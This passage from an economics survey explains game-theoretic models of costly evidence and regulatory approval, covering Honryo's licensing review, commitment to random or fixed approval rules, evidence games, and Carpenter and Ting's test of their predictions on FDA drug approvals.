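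The argument that the agency's best equilibrium is unique rests mostly on this comparison. If a higher type gives up early when a lower type could have taken its place, swapping the two reduces the number of weak firms needed. In a longer review this reduction grows from step to step, because with fewer firms to examine at one stage, the agency needs fewer weak firms to justify its request at the stage before. Honryo shows that an equilibrium can't be the best one if such a swap is still possible.

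He also proves that the best equilibrium has the longest possible run of evidence. The example has a shorter equilibrium, in which the agency always approves after two good reports. It rests on the belief that firms would not answer a request for a third. All 200 type-2 firms then apply and get licences. Another 35 type-1 firms start, and some of them get licences too. The value of the review falls to 0.056.

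Firms prefer the shorter review, which is worth 0.288 to them averaged over all types, compared with 0.128 for the longer one. So the shorter equilibrium is also Pareto-efficient, and we cannot choose between the two on efficiency grounds. Honryo's preference for the decision-maker's best equilibrium is reasonable if the agency can shape expectations about how many reports it wants. But an industry that has always used two reports might well continue to.

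### When the simple procedure works

The backward calculation assumed that there were enough type-1 firms to fill the gap at the second step. Honryo gives a condition that guarantees this at every step. For each weak type j, calculate

R(j) = f(j) (−E_j − k_S) / Σ_{i>j} f(i).

R(j) is the highest examination cost the agency would pay to screen out type j if all firms of that type and above were still in the review. The condition is that R(j) falls as j rises. It holds here, since R(j) is 0.364 for type 0, 0.361 for type 1 and 0.24 for type 2. The longest possible review then ends at the last report whose cost is worth paying. The examination cost k is 0.05, well below 0.24, so the agency can go on to a third report.

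Suppose instead that the condition fails because only 20 firms in 1,000 are type 1 and 530 are type 0. Even if all 20 applied, refusing them would save the agency 13.0, less than the 14.6 it would cost to examine the second reports of the other 292 firms, so the agency would not ask for a second report. A three-report review is still possible, but only if about five more type-2 firms start and then give up after one report, despite having a second.

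A long review also can't screen out firms whose approval harms the agency less than waiting through a silent period does, however common each type is. For example, if the agency's loss were only 0.04 from approving a type-2 pump and 0.05 from a silent period, it would rather license a type-2 firm than wait.

### What changes when costs change

Cheaper examination deters weak firms, and the effect builds up over a longer review. Halving the examination cost k from 0.05 to 0.025 halves the probability that a type-2 firm starts, from 0.208 to 0.104, and cuts the probability for a type-1 firm by more than half, from 0.090 to 0.042. The agency pays less for each second report and has fewer of them to examine, because some type-2 firms have gone. The value of the review rises to 0.142.

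Honryo proves that wrong decisions disappear as k approaches zero, provided a silent period costs no more than a report. If both costs were 0.005 in the example, the agency would license fewer than two weak firms in every 1,000 instead of 19. The review would be worth 0.192 to the agency, close to the 0.200 it could get if it knew every firm's type.

As in the two-report case, the firm's cost c has no effect on the agency's payoff, but it does affect how long the review lasts. If c falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the agency approves only 10% of the time after a first or second report, and a strong firm shows 2.71 reports on average instead of 2.44. Strong firms still gain from the lower cost, because their expected payoff in a review of up to n reports is V(1 − c/V)^n, which rises here from 0.512 to 0.729.

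Longer reviews also make "success with regret" possible at lower values of c. A strong firm can spend more than a licence is worth only if c is above half of V with two reports, or above a third of V with three. At c = 0.4, 36% of strong firms show all three reports and spend 1.2 on a licence worth 1.

Whether firms benefit from an agency with very high costs depends on whether the average firm is worth approving. An agency asks for less as its costs rise, and at very high costs it decides on every firm unseen. It then approves everybody if the average firm is worth approving, which is the best outcome for firms. Otherwise it rejects everybody, and firms do best with an agency whose costs are moderate.

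The example shows this if the agency's loss from approving a type-2 pump is 0.10 instead of 0.35, so that type-2 firms are only slightly weak.

| Cost of examining a report, k | What the agency does | Average payoff to firms |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.04 | Asks for up to three reports | 0.128 |
| From 0.04 to about 0.15 | Asks for up to two reports | 0.288 |
| Above about 0.15 | Rejects every firm unseen | 0 |

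A reviewer in the middle range does not think catching type-2 firms is worth a third report, so these firms get licences, and strong firms get theirs with fewer reports. Firms gain nothing from a small rise in k within a range, because the chance of approval at each step depends on c and V. Their payoff changes only when the maximum number of reports changes.

### The likeness to a war of attrition

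In a war of attrition, two sides use up resources to stay in a contest, and the first to give up loses. Honryo's review is similar because the agency considers a firm more likely to be strong the longer it lasts.

*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) analyses a monopolist facing a series of possible rivals. Each rival decides whether to enter the market, and if one enters, the monopolist either fights or gives way. The rivals do not know whether the monopolist is weak or strong. A weak monopolist loses 1 by fighting, while a strong one would rather fight than give way. Whenever a rival stays out, the monopolist gets *a*.

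A weak monopolist sometimes fights to look strong. Suppose rivals initially think there is a 10% chance that the monopolist is strong, and that a rival gains 0.5 by entering if the monopolist doesn't fight and loses 0.5 if it does. With three rivals left, the first enters and a weak monopolist fights a third of the time. If it fights, the next rival raises its estimate to 25%, which leaves it indifferent between entering and staying out. If that rival enters and the monopolist fights again, the last rival's estimate is 50%.

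The indifferent rival stays out with probability 1/a. A weak monopolist that fights therefore gives up 1 for a 1/a chance of gaining a, so it is indifferent too. In both games, the chance of success at the next step equals the cost of trying divided by the prize, which is c/V in the licensing agency's case.

Kreps and Wilson also let the monopolist be unsure about a single rival it meets repeatedly. Strong players on either side then never give in, and weak ones choose at random when to stop. Each round of fighting makes both sides look stronger. Kreps and Wilson call this a game of "chicken" and note that it is close to the war of attrition. Unlike in licensing, the prize shrinks as the contest goes on, because the winner has less time left to enjoy it. To keep fighting, a weak player therefore needs a better chance that its opponent is about to give in. A licence keeps its value throughout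 Honryo's review, so the chance of early approval is the same after every report but the last.

Ordover and Rubinstein (1986), in *A Sequential Concession Game with Asymmetric Information*, studied a contest in which only one side knows how it will end. Sobel (1989) describes a legal version in *An Analysis of Discovery Rules*. Two parties have a fixed number of chances to concede before a trial, and only one knows what the court would decide. The informed party concedes with a large probability at the start. After that, each side concedes just often enough to keep the other indifferent. Weak firms behave similarly in the licensing example. Of the 450 that have at least one good report, 386 give up before showing anything, and the rest leave gradually.

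Honryo stresses that his model also differs from these contests in how information comes out. A weak monopolist can always fight once more if it is willing to pay, but a firm with only two good reports cannot show a third. The agency therefore learns from the evidence itself as well as from the firm's willingness to go on, though at the start it learns mostly from willingness. In the example, a quarter of all firms are strong. If every firm with a good report showed it, the first report would raise that share to only 36%, because it would rule out only type 0. The share actually rises to 80%, because most weak firms do not think applying is worthwhile.

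The strong players differ too. A strong monopolist prefers fighting for its own sake, while a strong firm shows its reports only because it expects them to win a licence. If it expected the agency to refuse, it would stay silent like the others.

### Questions the model leaves open

Honryo treats all good reports as equal, so that only their number matters, but real reports usually differ in how informative they are. The agency would learn more from a test of whether the pump's alarm works than from a test of its battery life, so a firm would have to decide which to show first. Showing the alarm test first might win early approval, but it would leave the firm with less to offer if the agency asked for more. The agency could also learn from the order the firm chose. Honryo raises the question of order but does not answer it. The backward procedure does not answer it either, because a firm's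 type would no longer be a single number.

He leaves open the case of several reports at once. He also doesn't explain why people trying to persuade others sometimes volunteer bad news, which never happens in his efficient equilibria.

Private costs may be the most important omission. Honryo expects them to make his game more like a war of attrition, and Kreps and Wilson's results suggest that even slight doubts about the other side could matter. In their example, a one-in-a-thousand chance that the monopolist is strong keeps rivals out as long as more than ten encounters remain. Honryo's agency handles only one application, but an agency that handles many might similarly insist on every report to look patient to later firms. Kreps and Wilson warn, however, that such results depend heavily on what the analyst assumes the players are unsure about, and that game theory does not help in choosing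 those assumptions.

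## When the decision-maker can commit to a rule

An agency that could commit to a rule in advance would still want to approve some firms at random. In the two-report example, its best rule is to approve 20% of firms after one good report and the rest only after two. Without commitment, the equilibrium odds are the same, but the agency is indifferent between approving a firm and asking for a second report. Under the rule, weak firms don't apply, so the agency would prefer to approve every firm after one good report. It asks 80% of them for a second only because it has committed to do so.

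### Promising odds or promising a number

Honryo shows that the best rule has this form for any number of reports. The agency chooses a target of m good reports and always approves a firm that reaches it. After each earlier good report, it approves with a probability just under c/V, and it rejects a firm that shows anything else. A firm that cannot reach the target then loses slightly, on average, by showing a report, so it stays silent. A higher probability would lead weak firms to apply, while a lower one would make the agency examine more reports from strong firms than it needs to.

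To keep the numbers simple, assume that weak firms stay silent even when the odds are exactly c/V. A firm that can reach the target shows, on average,

L_m = [1 − (1 − c/V)^m] / (c/V)

reports, and the rule is worth

Σ_{j≥m} f(j) (E_j − k L_m) − k_S Σ_{j<m} f(j)

to the agency. With two reports L_2 is 1.8, so the value is 0.3 × (0.8 − 0.18) − 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.151.

An agency may find it hard to commit to a set probability of approval, so Honryo also considers a fixed rule. The agency promises to approve a firm after a set number of good reports and to reject any firm that stops earlier. When that number is two, this is the same requirement that failed without commitment.

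| | Value to the agency | Payoff of a strong firm | Weak firms licensed per 1,000 applicants | Reports examined per 1,000 applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No commitment | 0.136 | 0.64 | 17 | 626 |
| Fixed rule | 0.145 | 0.60 | 0 | 600 |
| Random rule | 0.151 | 0.64 | 0 | 540 |

In equilibrium, the agency is indifferent after one good report, so it could ask every firm for a second report without changing its payoff. It would then never license a weak firm, but it would still have examined first reports from 86 of them. The fixed rule saves the cost of those 86 reports, or 0.0086 per applicant. The random rule also saves another 0.006 by letting the agency approve 60 of the 300 strong firms without examining their second report.

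The fixed rule removes strong firms' chance of early approval, and it can deter every firm from applying. Suppose each report costs the firm 0.6, so that 2c exceeds V. No firm would then start a review that was certain to require both reports. The agency could promise to approve after one report instead, but that rule is worth −0.005 to it, so its best fixed rule is to reject everybody. The agency does better without commitment, where the review is still worth 0.136 because strong firms start in the hope of early approval. Honryo proves that the fixed rule beats the equilibrium whenever V covers the cost of every report the equilibrium might require.

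The random rule remains useful when costs are high because firms still have a chance of early approval. At c = 0.6, the agency can approve 60% of firms after one report without attracting weak ones, and the rule is worth 0.163 to the agency, more than at c = 0.2.

In the three-report example, the agency gets 0.120 without commitment, 0.125 with the fixed rule and 0.132 with the random one. Strong firms again do equally well under the random rule and in equilibrium. Honryo concludes that the random rule is a Pareto improvement in general because it shortens the review. That seems too strong. Without commitment, the agency can ask for another report only if enough weak firms might fail to produce it, and commitment removes this limit. If licensing a type-2 pump costs the agency only 0.10 and examining a report costs 0.045, the equilibrium stops at two reports and firms' average payoff is 0.288.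 A committed agency does best to require three, which raises its payoff from 0.111 to 0.135 but cuts the firms' average to 0.128, because type-2 firms no longer get licences.

The agency must also keep the outcome of its lottery secret until the firm has paid for its report. If it drew first and announced whether one report or two would be enough, then one time in five every type-1 firm would apply. The agency's average payoff would be 0.2 × (−0.005) + 0.8 × 0.145 = 0.115, which is less than it gets without commitment.

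### When the best rule needs no lottery

If evidence costs nothing to show, an agency may lose nothing by announcing the result of its random draw before applicants choose what to show. Glazer and Rubinstein (2006) studied a case of this kind, in which the sender chooses what to show and the decision-maker accepts or rejects. They proved that the best rule is deterministic, according to *Algorithmic Persuasion with Evidence* (Hoefer, Manurangsi and Psomas, 2020).

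An example shows why an agency that can commit to a rule doesn't need to accept at random. Suppose the agency approves a firm that shows a good alarm test 70% of the time and one that shows a good battery test 30% of the time. Each firm shows whichever report gives it the better chance. The agency could instead draw a random number between 0 and 1, announce it before firms choose what to show, and accept every report whose original chance of approval is at least that high. Every firm would have the same chance of approval as before. The random rule is therefore an average of three fixed rules: accept both reports, accept only the alarm test, or accept neither. At least one of these must be as good for the agency as the average.

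Glazer and Rubinstein also proved that the decision-maker can follow her best rule in equilibrium without promising to. Suppose each firm can show only one of its two reports, and the agency wants to license pumps that passed both tests and counts wrong approvals and wrong rejections equally. Of every 100 firms, 40 passed both tests, 10 passed only the alarm test, 30 passed only the battery test and 20 passed neither. The best rule is to approve any firm that shows a good alarm test, which produces 10 wrong approvals. The agency has no reason to depart from this rule, because 40 of the 50 firms it approves passed both tests and none of the firms it rejects did.

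Commitment could still help the agency here, because there is a worse equilibrium. If every firm that passed both tests shows the battery report, 40 of the 70 firms with that report are worth approving. The agency approves all 70 and rejects the firms that show a good alarm test, all of which failed the battery test. It makes 30 wrong approvals instead of 10. Hoefer and his co-authors prove that a decision-maker using the best rule is right at most twice as often as in the worst equilibrium.

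They also show that finding the best rule is computationally harder than finding an equilibrium. Repeatedly solving a standard network-flow problem always finds an equilibrium efficiently. Either approving everybody or rejecting everybody is right at least half the time, so the better of the two does at least half as well as the best rule. No efficient method can guarantee noticeably more than that in every case unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe. But if no type has more than two messages to choose from, an efficient method comes within a factor of 1.1 of the best rule. If the sender commits instead, no efficient method can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best result.

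In Glazer and Rubinstein's earlier model, from 2004, the decision-maker does sometimes need a lottery. The sender describes several features of his case, and the decision-maker can check only one, as in the earlier three-feature example. The sender has to act before he knows the result of the lottery, like a firm in Honryo's game.

In *Credibility and determinism in a game of persuasion* (2011), Sher extended the 2006 results to decisions with more than two outcomes. The best rule is still deterministic and still needs no commitment if the decision-maker's payoff is a concave function of the sender's, which means the decision-maker never prefers a gamble to its average. For example, an agency that wants the number of hospitals to match a pump's quality would rather grant 45 hospitals for certain than toss a coin between 0 and 90.

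Sher's 2014 paper compares rules under which the decision-maker judges a single disclosure with rules under which she can ask questions. He finds that the two do equally well, and that she does not need to randomise, under a condition he calls foresight. Each sender worth accepting must have one best piece of evidence, meaning that any unworthy sender who could show it could also show everything else the worthy sender has. The three-feature example fails this condition because a sender who can match one feature may not be able to match the others. A pump maker who could show both good reports together, free of charge, would satisfy it, since no type-1 firm can do the same. So the difficulty in Honryo's game is not a lack of convincing evidence.

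### Why commitment adds nothing in evidence games

In Glazer and Rubinstein's models, some equilibrium matches the best rule, but others may not. Hart, Kremer and Perry (2017), in *Evidence Games*, identify a class of games in which a slight preference for the truth rules out the equilibria that don't. In these games, the sender shows all or part of his evidence once, and the decision-maker then chooses a reward on a continuous scale. Every sender wants the largest possible reward. Whatever the decision-maker believes, one reward is best for her, and she does worse the further she moves from it in either direction.

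In their example, a dean wants to pay a professor what he is worth. Half of professors have no evidence and are worth 60 on average. A quarter can prove that they are worth 90, and a quarter have evidence, such as a rejection letter, that they are worth only 30. In equilibrium, professors with good evidence show it and get 90. The others show nothing and get 50, their average worth.

The dean cannot do better by promising to reward candour. A professor will show his rejection letter only if it earns him at least as much as silence. Since he is worth less than a professor with no evidence, paying him more than that professor would move at least one of the two salaries further from the right level. The dean therefore does best to pay both 50. Hart and colleagues build their general proof on this conflict. In the equilibria they select, senders only pretend to be types worth more than themselves,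 so a rule that rewarded the two types differently would have to give the less valuable type the larger reward.

The preference for truth means that a sender tells the whole truth if he would do no better by hiding something, and that the decision-maker takes an unexpected disclosure at face value. Suppose some professors have both an acceptance letter and a rejection letter. Then there is an equilibrium in which nobody shows anything and everyone gets 60, because the dean would suspect anybody who showed an acceptance letter of hiding a rejection. If he took the letter at face value, he would pay its owner 102, and professors would start to show their letters.

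Messages are free for both sides in evidence games but costly for both in Honryo's game. The decision-maker's cost makes commitment valuable. If examining reports were free, the pump agency would get 0.205 with or without a promise. Lipman (2023), in *Hotelling Lectures*, also notes that the usual models assume evidence is free to receive, and treats costly verification as an alternative. The firm's cost matters too, because without it no promise can deter weak firms.

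### A plain yes or no

Unlike a dean setting a salary, a licensing agency often can't adjust its answer by small amounts. The probability of approval can then replace the salary. In a 2015 version of their paper, Hart and colleagues observe that the decision-maker's expected payoff is linear in this probability, which is why Glazer and Rubinstein's result fits the framework of Hart and colleagues. The best rule is still the outcome of some equilibrium.

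However, the preference for truth no longer reliably selects that equilibrium. Jiang shows this with the aircraft example, in which the regulator rejects every design. A manufacturer with records of test failures then loses nothing by disclosing them, so it would disclose them if it leaned towards the truth. But the regulator would then approve empty files, and the manufacturer would go back to hiding its failures, so no equilibrium satisfies both parts of the preference for truth. Jiang restores an equilibrium through purification. Because the regulator may privately lean towards approval, an empty file always has some chance of success. The manufacturer therefore always hides its failures, and the regulator almost always rejects.

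Committing to a rule would not get good designs approved either. Whatever rule the regulator announces, a manufacturer with failures can submit an empty file, so bad designs are approved at least as often as good ones. At that rate, the regulator loses more from approving bad designs than it gains from approving good ones, so its best rule is to reject everything.

The result may fail if the agency has a third option, such as a provisional licence. Suppose a firm values a provisional licence exactly as much as an even chance of a full one. The agency can then give the firm the same payoff with either the provisional licence or a lottery for the full one. Hart and his co-authors' argument extends to this case if the agency would choose the same option for every type of firm, but not if it would choose the provisional licence for some types and the lottery for others.

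### Evidence the sender has to look for

Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2023), in *Mechanism Design for Acquisition of/Stochastic Evidence*, let the sender search for evidence without knowing what he will find. In one example, an employer must decide whether to hire a worker at a fixed wage of 3. The worker's productivity is either 4 or 1, with equal probability. The worker chooses a task to provide evidence of his productivity. The task's result may be random, but on average it must equal his productivity.

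A strong worker chooses a task that always yields 4, while a weak worker chooses one that yields 4 a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise. The employer hires anyone who delivers 4, because such workers have an average productivity of 3.4. She could do no better by announcing a rule in advance. The employer never randomises, but acceptance looks random because weak workers' results are random and get them hired 25% of the time.

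Ben-Porath and his co-authors also give a general condition under which the decision-maker gains nothing from commitment. If all the sender's optimal replies to the best rule the decision-maker could announce give the decision-maker the same payoff, some Nash equilibrium without commitment does as well for the decision-maker as the rule. They extend this result to perfect Bayesian equilibrium under further assumptions, which are without loss of generality when the choice is only to accept or reject.

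Honryo's game fails both this test and Hancart's. Under the random rule, type-1 firms are indifferent about showing their reports. If they all showed them, the agency's payoff would fall from 0.151 to 0.083.

Commitment can also regain its value when the sender secretly influences quality at a cost. Preusser (2022), in *Costly Evidence and the Value of Commitment*, describes a regional government that invests in a project and then asks an agency to fund it. If the agency funds every project worth more than it costs, the government aims for projects that only just qualify, and the agency gains almost nothing. An agency that can commit sets a higher standard. It may also have to fund some very poor projects with a fixed probability, because the government would otherwise find the investment too risky. Unlike Honryo's lottery, which saves the decision-maker some of her costs, this one compensates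 the sender for his.

### Can applicants check the odds?

Honryo raises a practical objection to his random rule. Applicants cannot verify that an agency is accepting at the odds it committed to, and the agency cannot prove it. When a firm gets a licence after one report, it may have been lucky, or the agency may have wanted to save work. If firms suspect that the agency is saving work, weak ones will apply again.

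Published records would help a little. An outsider with about 250 decisions could tell an approval rate of 25% from one of 20%, but telling 21% from 20% would take more than 6,000. The agency can allow for this imprecision by promising a lower chance of approval than it needs to. In the baseline example, promising 15% lowers its payoff by only 0.0015 per applicant, and weak firms would stay away even if they suspected that the true rate was 19%.

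A better solution might be a lottery that outsiders can audit. The agency could announce that it will use the last digit of a public lottery number, drawn the day after a firm files its first good report. It would approve the firm on a 0 or 1 and ask for a second report on any other digit. Neither side could know the result when the firm filed. Officials may dislike treating identical firms differently, and firms may object. But a strong firm that loses the draw can still get its licence by showing its second report, so the draw works like a random inspection, deciding only which firms must show more evidence.

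The fixed rule is easier to police, since a single licence granted after one report would prove that the agency had broken it. In the baseline example, the fixed rule also achieves about three-fifths of the gain from commitment. The case for a random rule is much stronger when reports are expensive for firms. At a cost of 0.6 per report, no fixed rule is worth anything to the agency, while the random rule is worth 0.163.

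## Withdrawal when test results are public

In Honryo's equilibrium, weak firms drop out because they have no more good reports to show. But firms that can't hide their results also drop out. Suppose the pump maker registers every test in advance and the agency sees each result as it arrives. The firm can no longer withhold a failure, but it still has to decide whether another test is worth paying for.

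The statistician Abraham Wald developed the standard theory of when to stop testing in the 1940s, for a single person who both pays for the tests and makes the decision. Let q be her current belief that the pump is good. In Wald's solution, she approves when q rises to an upper threshold S, rejects when it falls to a lower threshold s, and keeps testing in between, where another result could still change her decision at a reasonable cost. Because her beliefs are right on average, the chance of reaching S before s is (q − s)/(S − s). If she starts at 0.4 with thresholds of 0.1 and 0.7, she approves half the time.

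### Splitting the statistician in two

*Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) divides Wald's problem between two players. The firm pays for the tests and gains V from approval whether or not the pump is good. The agency decides whether to approve the pump. It gains from approving a good one and loses from approving a bad one. Both players start with the same belief and see the same results, so neither has private information.

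The firm controls the lower threshold, because nobody can make it go on testing. If testing costs c per unit of time and r is the discount rate, its expected payoff is

ΨV − (1 − ψ − Ψ)c/r,

where Ψ and ψ are the discounted probabilities of reaching S first and s first. The firm chooses s to maximise this. The higher the agency sets S, the sooner the firm gives up, since it has further to go.

The agency's choice of S depends on its powers. Under sender authority, the firm makes a single take-it-or-leave-it request, so it stops testing as soon as approval is barely worthwhile for the agency. Without commitment, the agency can always wait for more evidence, and it sets a higher threshold because it benefits from the tests without paying for them. An agency that can commit to a threshold chooses one in between, giving up some certainty so that the firm will test for longer.

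An example without discounting shows how much this matters. Suppose 40% of pumps are good. The agency gains 1 from approving a good pump and loses 2 from approving a bad one, so approval is worthwhile once q reaches two-thirds. A licence is worth 1 to the firm, which spends about 0.14 on tests on average under sender authority. The last row shows the outcome when a single planner maximises the sum of the two payoffs.

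| Arrangement | Approval at | Firm gives up at | Bad pumps approved per 1,000 | Good pumps abandoned per 1,000 | Agency's payoff | Joint payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender authority | 0.67 | 0.10 | 176 | 47 | 0 | 0.385 |
| Agency commits | 0.92 | 0.20 | 22 | 142 | 0.213 | 0.310 |
| No commitment | 1 | Immediately | 0 | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| Single planner | 0.74 | 0.10 | 122 | 53 | 0.104 | 0.391 |

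The third row is extreme because this agency loses nothing by waiting. It always wants one more test, so no firm starts. With discounting, the agency would eventually stop asking for tests, but its threshold would still be higher than under commitment. Henry and Ottaviani prove that the agency and the firm both do better when the agency can commit.

They also show that sender authority gives the highest joint payoff of the three arrangements when tests are expensive enough. If tests were free, commitment would do best in the example, by 0.8 to 0.6, because the agency could insist on certainty without losing any good pumps. When tests are costly, a demanding agency drives away firms with good pumps, and it also ignores what the licence is worth to the firm. With enough discounting, sender authority gives the highest joint payoff at any cost of testing.

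This result depends on giving the firm's profit the same weight as the harm to patients. A third of the pumps approved under sender authority are bad, and the agency gains nothing on average from its review. An agency that exists to protect patients has good reason to prefer the second row.

An agency that maximises the joint payoff may also want to discourage testing. Henry and Ottaviani find that firms test too much when the product's price is high, and that the agency should then commit to a stricter standard than it would choose without commitment.

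In all these versions, the firm withdraws after enough bad news and the agency never approves at random. At a given belief, a firm either continues or stops, so the agency has no hidden weak firms to deter.

### Private information and public trials

Approval is random again when the firm knows more than the trials reveal. In *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (2007), Carpenter and Ting study a firm that can run up to two trials, each a public success or failure. Before each trial, the firm can instead submit the product for approval or withdraw it. After a second trial, it must submit or withdraw. The regulator decides whether to approve the product only if the firm submits it.

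Quality, x, is the probability that a trial succeeds. Nobody knows x exactly, but it follows a Beta distribution with parameters θ and n, written here so that its mean is θ/n. The firm's private information is equivalent to having seen θ successes in n earlier trials, where θ is m for the high type and m − 1 for the low type. The regulator knows only that a share p of firms are high types. Each public success adds one to both θ and n, and each failure adds one to n alone.

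Approval gives the firm x and the regulator x − z, where z is the regulator's quality standard. A trial costs the firm c_e and a submission costs it c_s. Carpenter and Ting assume that z lies between m/n and (m + 1)/(n + 2). Under this assumption, no product is acceptable without a trial, a high type needs one success, and a low type needs two.

Suppose m is 3, n is 10 and 30% of firms are high types. The standard is 0.32, a trial costs 0.003 and a submission costs 0.12. In one equilibrium, the high type submits as soon as it has a success and withdraws only after two failures. The low type and the regulator behave as follows.

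| Public record | Expected quality, high type | Expected quality, low type | What the low type does | Chance of approval if submitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trials | 0.300 | 0.200 | Runs a trial | 0 |
| Success | 0.364 | 0.273 | Submits 59%, tests again 41% | 64% |
| Failure | 0.273 | 0.182 | Withdraws 89%, tests again 11% | 0 |
| Success, success | 0.417 | 0.333 | Submits | 100% |
| Success, failure | 0.333 | 0.250 | Withdraws | 0 |
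| Failure, success | 0.333 | 0.250 | Submits | 55% |
| Failure, failure | 0.250 | 0.167 | Withdraws | 0 |

The regulator therefore randomises after either of two records, a single success or a failure followed by a success. She would approve a high type and refuse a low type, but she cannot tell them apart. As in Honryo's game, each side keeps the other indifferent. If all low types with a single success submitted, average quality would be 0.308, so only some of them submit, just few enough to raise the average to her standard of 0.32.

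After a single success, her probability of approval is

(m + 1)/(n + 2) − (n + 1)c_e/m + (n + 1 − m)c_s/m,

and after a failure and then a success it is

[(n + 2)/m] × [(n + 1)c_e/(m − 1) + c_s].

The second formula makes the low type indifferent between withdrawing after a failure and paying for one more trial. Out of 1,000 firms, 560 are low types whose first trial fails, and 500 of those withdraw immediately. All their test results are public, and they withdraw because they privately know that a second trial has poor odds.

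The same evidence can also lead to different decisions depending on its order. A firm with a success followed by a failure is always rejected, while the reverse order gives a 55% chance of approval. High types submit after a first success, so a firm that tests again after one reveals that it is a low type.

### Why submitting early can signal strength

The high type with an early success runs fewer trials than the low type, whereas in many signalling models strong senders prove themselves by spending more. Submitting at once costs 0.12 and gives a 64% chance of approval. Testing again costs 0.003, and the firm then pays the 0.12 only if the second trial succeeds. The high type is more willing to submit at once because it expects a better product. Submitting at once is worth 0.114 to the high type and testing again is worth 0.105, while the low type gets 0.055 either way.

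When the regulator has to randomise after a single success, this equilibrium requires submission to cost sufficiently more than testing. Specifically, c_s − c_e must exceed m(m + 1)/[(n + 1)(n + 2)], which is 0.091 in the example. Cheap trials also help the regulator indirectly, because they give a low type a good alternative and so make it less tempted to submit early.

The example has another equilibrium, in which the regulator refuses any firm with only one trial and every firm with a success tests again. The regulator approves 48% of submissions with a success followed by a failure, and 89% of low types with that record withdraw. Approval and withdrawal are therefore both still random, but at different points. *A Theory of Approval Regulation* (Carpenter and Ting, 2004), an earlier draft of the paper, selected the equilibrium with early submissions, but the published version does not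 choose between the two.

Private information does not always lead to randomisation. If at least 42% of firms were high types, the regulator would approve every firm after a single success. If submission cost 0.24, every low type would withdraw after a first failure, so the regulator could safely approve any firm that failed first and then succeeded.

### The test on FDA approvals

Carpenter and Ting tested their predictions about wrong approvals on drugs approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Their model predicts that, among firms with low testing costs, even lower costs lead to more wrong approvals after short development and fewer after long development. In the example, cutting the cost of a trial from 0.003 to 0.001 raises the share of early submissions that are wrongly approved from 30.8% to 31.2%. For submissions with a failure and then a success, the share falls from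 8.7% to 8.0%.

They assumed that experienced firms have lower testing costs, and measured experience by how many drugs a firm had previously taken into clinical development. They used two main samples. For the first, 196 drugs approved between 1976 and 1985, they measured error by how many lines a government report devoted to significant later changes to a drug's label. For the second, 1,071 drugs approved from 1984 onwards, they counted a drug's removal from at least one highly developed foreign market as an error. About 6% of the drugs in the second sample were removed from such a market.

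The table gives the estimated effect of experience on each measure, with standard errors in brackets and the number of drugs after the semicolon. Long development means more than 72 months in the first sample and more than 120 in the second. The two columns use different scales, so only the signs and precision are comparable.

| Firms and development time | Predicted sign | Label changes | Foreign removals |
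|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced, short | + | 0.173 (0.071); 18 | 0.371 (0.453); 45 |
| Experienced, long | − | −0.026 (0.014); 66 | −0.362 (0.179); 205 |
| Less experienced, short | 0 | 0.085 (0.362); 19 | 0.497 (0.327); 78 |
| Less experienced, long | 0 | 0.036 (0.125); 93 | −0.041 (0.155); 360 |

The evidence is stronger for drugs with long development. For these drugs, the foreign-removal estimate is significant at the 5% level. The label estimate just misses that level but reaches it, at −0.059 (0.023), when the cut-off is 96 months. The evidence for drugs with short development is weak. The only significant estimate is based on 18 drugs, and it shrinks to 0.019 (0.032) when the sample includes drugs with up to 96 months of development.

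Carpenter and Ting also looked at submission costs. The model predicts more wrong approvals when these costs are higher. A 1992 law introduced user fees that paid for more FDA reviewers, and Carpenter and Ting argue that the law reduced the overall cost of submitting a drug because faster approval was worth more than the fee. Shorter approval times were associated with fewer errors, but the relationship was significant only when they defined an error as a drug that had failed to enter five or more foreign markets. They acknowledge that other changes over the same years, such as better detection of hazards, could explain the relationship.

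The samples also contain only approved drugs, while the predictions concern all submissions. In the example, 48% of early approvals go to low types whatever a trial costs, because the regulator's indifference fixes that share. Trial costs can change the error rate among approved drugs only by changing which kinds of cases are approved. The study therefore gives some support to the predicted pattern of errors but does not show that the FDA approves at random. It also does not test the theory of withdrawal, although withdrawal may well be common. Of 16,723 drugs with reliable clinical data, firms had submitted only 2,789 and had abandoned the rest or left their status unresolved.

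### A standard that falls as firms lose hope

In Henry and Ottaviani's model, the agency commits to a single threshold. In *Experimentation and Approval Mechanisms*, McClellan (2022) lets the agency commit to any rule, including one that depends on the whole history of results, and finds that a fixed threshold is no longer best.

In the pump example, the agency's best fixed threshold was 0.92, and the firm gave up when the belief fell to 0.20, leaving the agency with nothing. Suppose that at that point the agency offers to approve at 0.80 instead. The firm then keeps testing until the belief either reaches 0.80, which has a 9% chance of happening, or falls to about 0.14. Approval at 0.80 is still worth 0.4 to the agency, so its expected payoff at the outset rises from 0.213 to about 0.239. The offer gives the firm no reason to quit earlier than before, because it only makes continuing more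 attractive.

Under McClellan's best rule, the agency makes this concession gradually. It keeps the threshold fixed until the firm is about to quit. After that, each time the evidence reaches a new low, the agency lowers the threshold just enough to keep the firm from quitting, and never raises it again. If the evidence becomes bad enough, the agency lets the firm quit. In practice, the agency could make such a concession by allowing a second trial after a failed one.

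Products that take longer to approve are therefore more likely to be bad. In the two-step version, 8% of pumps approved at the first threshold are bad, compared with 20% at the second. The rule needs no lottery, although McClellan allows the agency to use one. It does not strictly need commitment either, since he finds an equilibrium without commitment with the same outcome. Henry and Ottaviani get a less favourable result because they consider only strategies that depend on the current belief.

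McClellan then assumes that the firm has private information about its chances. The agency would like to offer optimistic firms a lower approval threshold, but pessimistic firms would claim to be optimistic. It can solve this problem with a fast track that has a low approval threshold and a failure threshold. A firm that hits the failure threshold may continue, but its approval threshold rises, then gradually falls as the evidence worsens. A pessimistic firm thinks it is more likely than an optimistic one to hit the failure threshold, so the prospect of a higher approval threshold deters it more from choosing the fast track.

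Here the agency does need commitment, because keeping its promises may mean approving products it would rather refuse. Higher testing costs can also help the agency by making it expensive for a firm to exaggerate its chances. If the firm has no private information, higher costs only make it harder to keep the firm from withdrawing.

### When survival is good news

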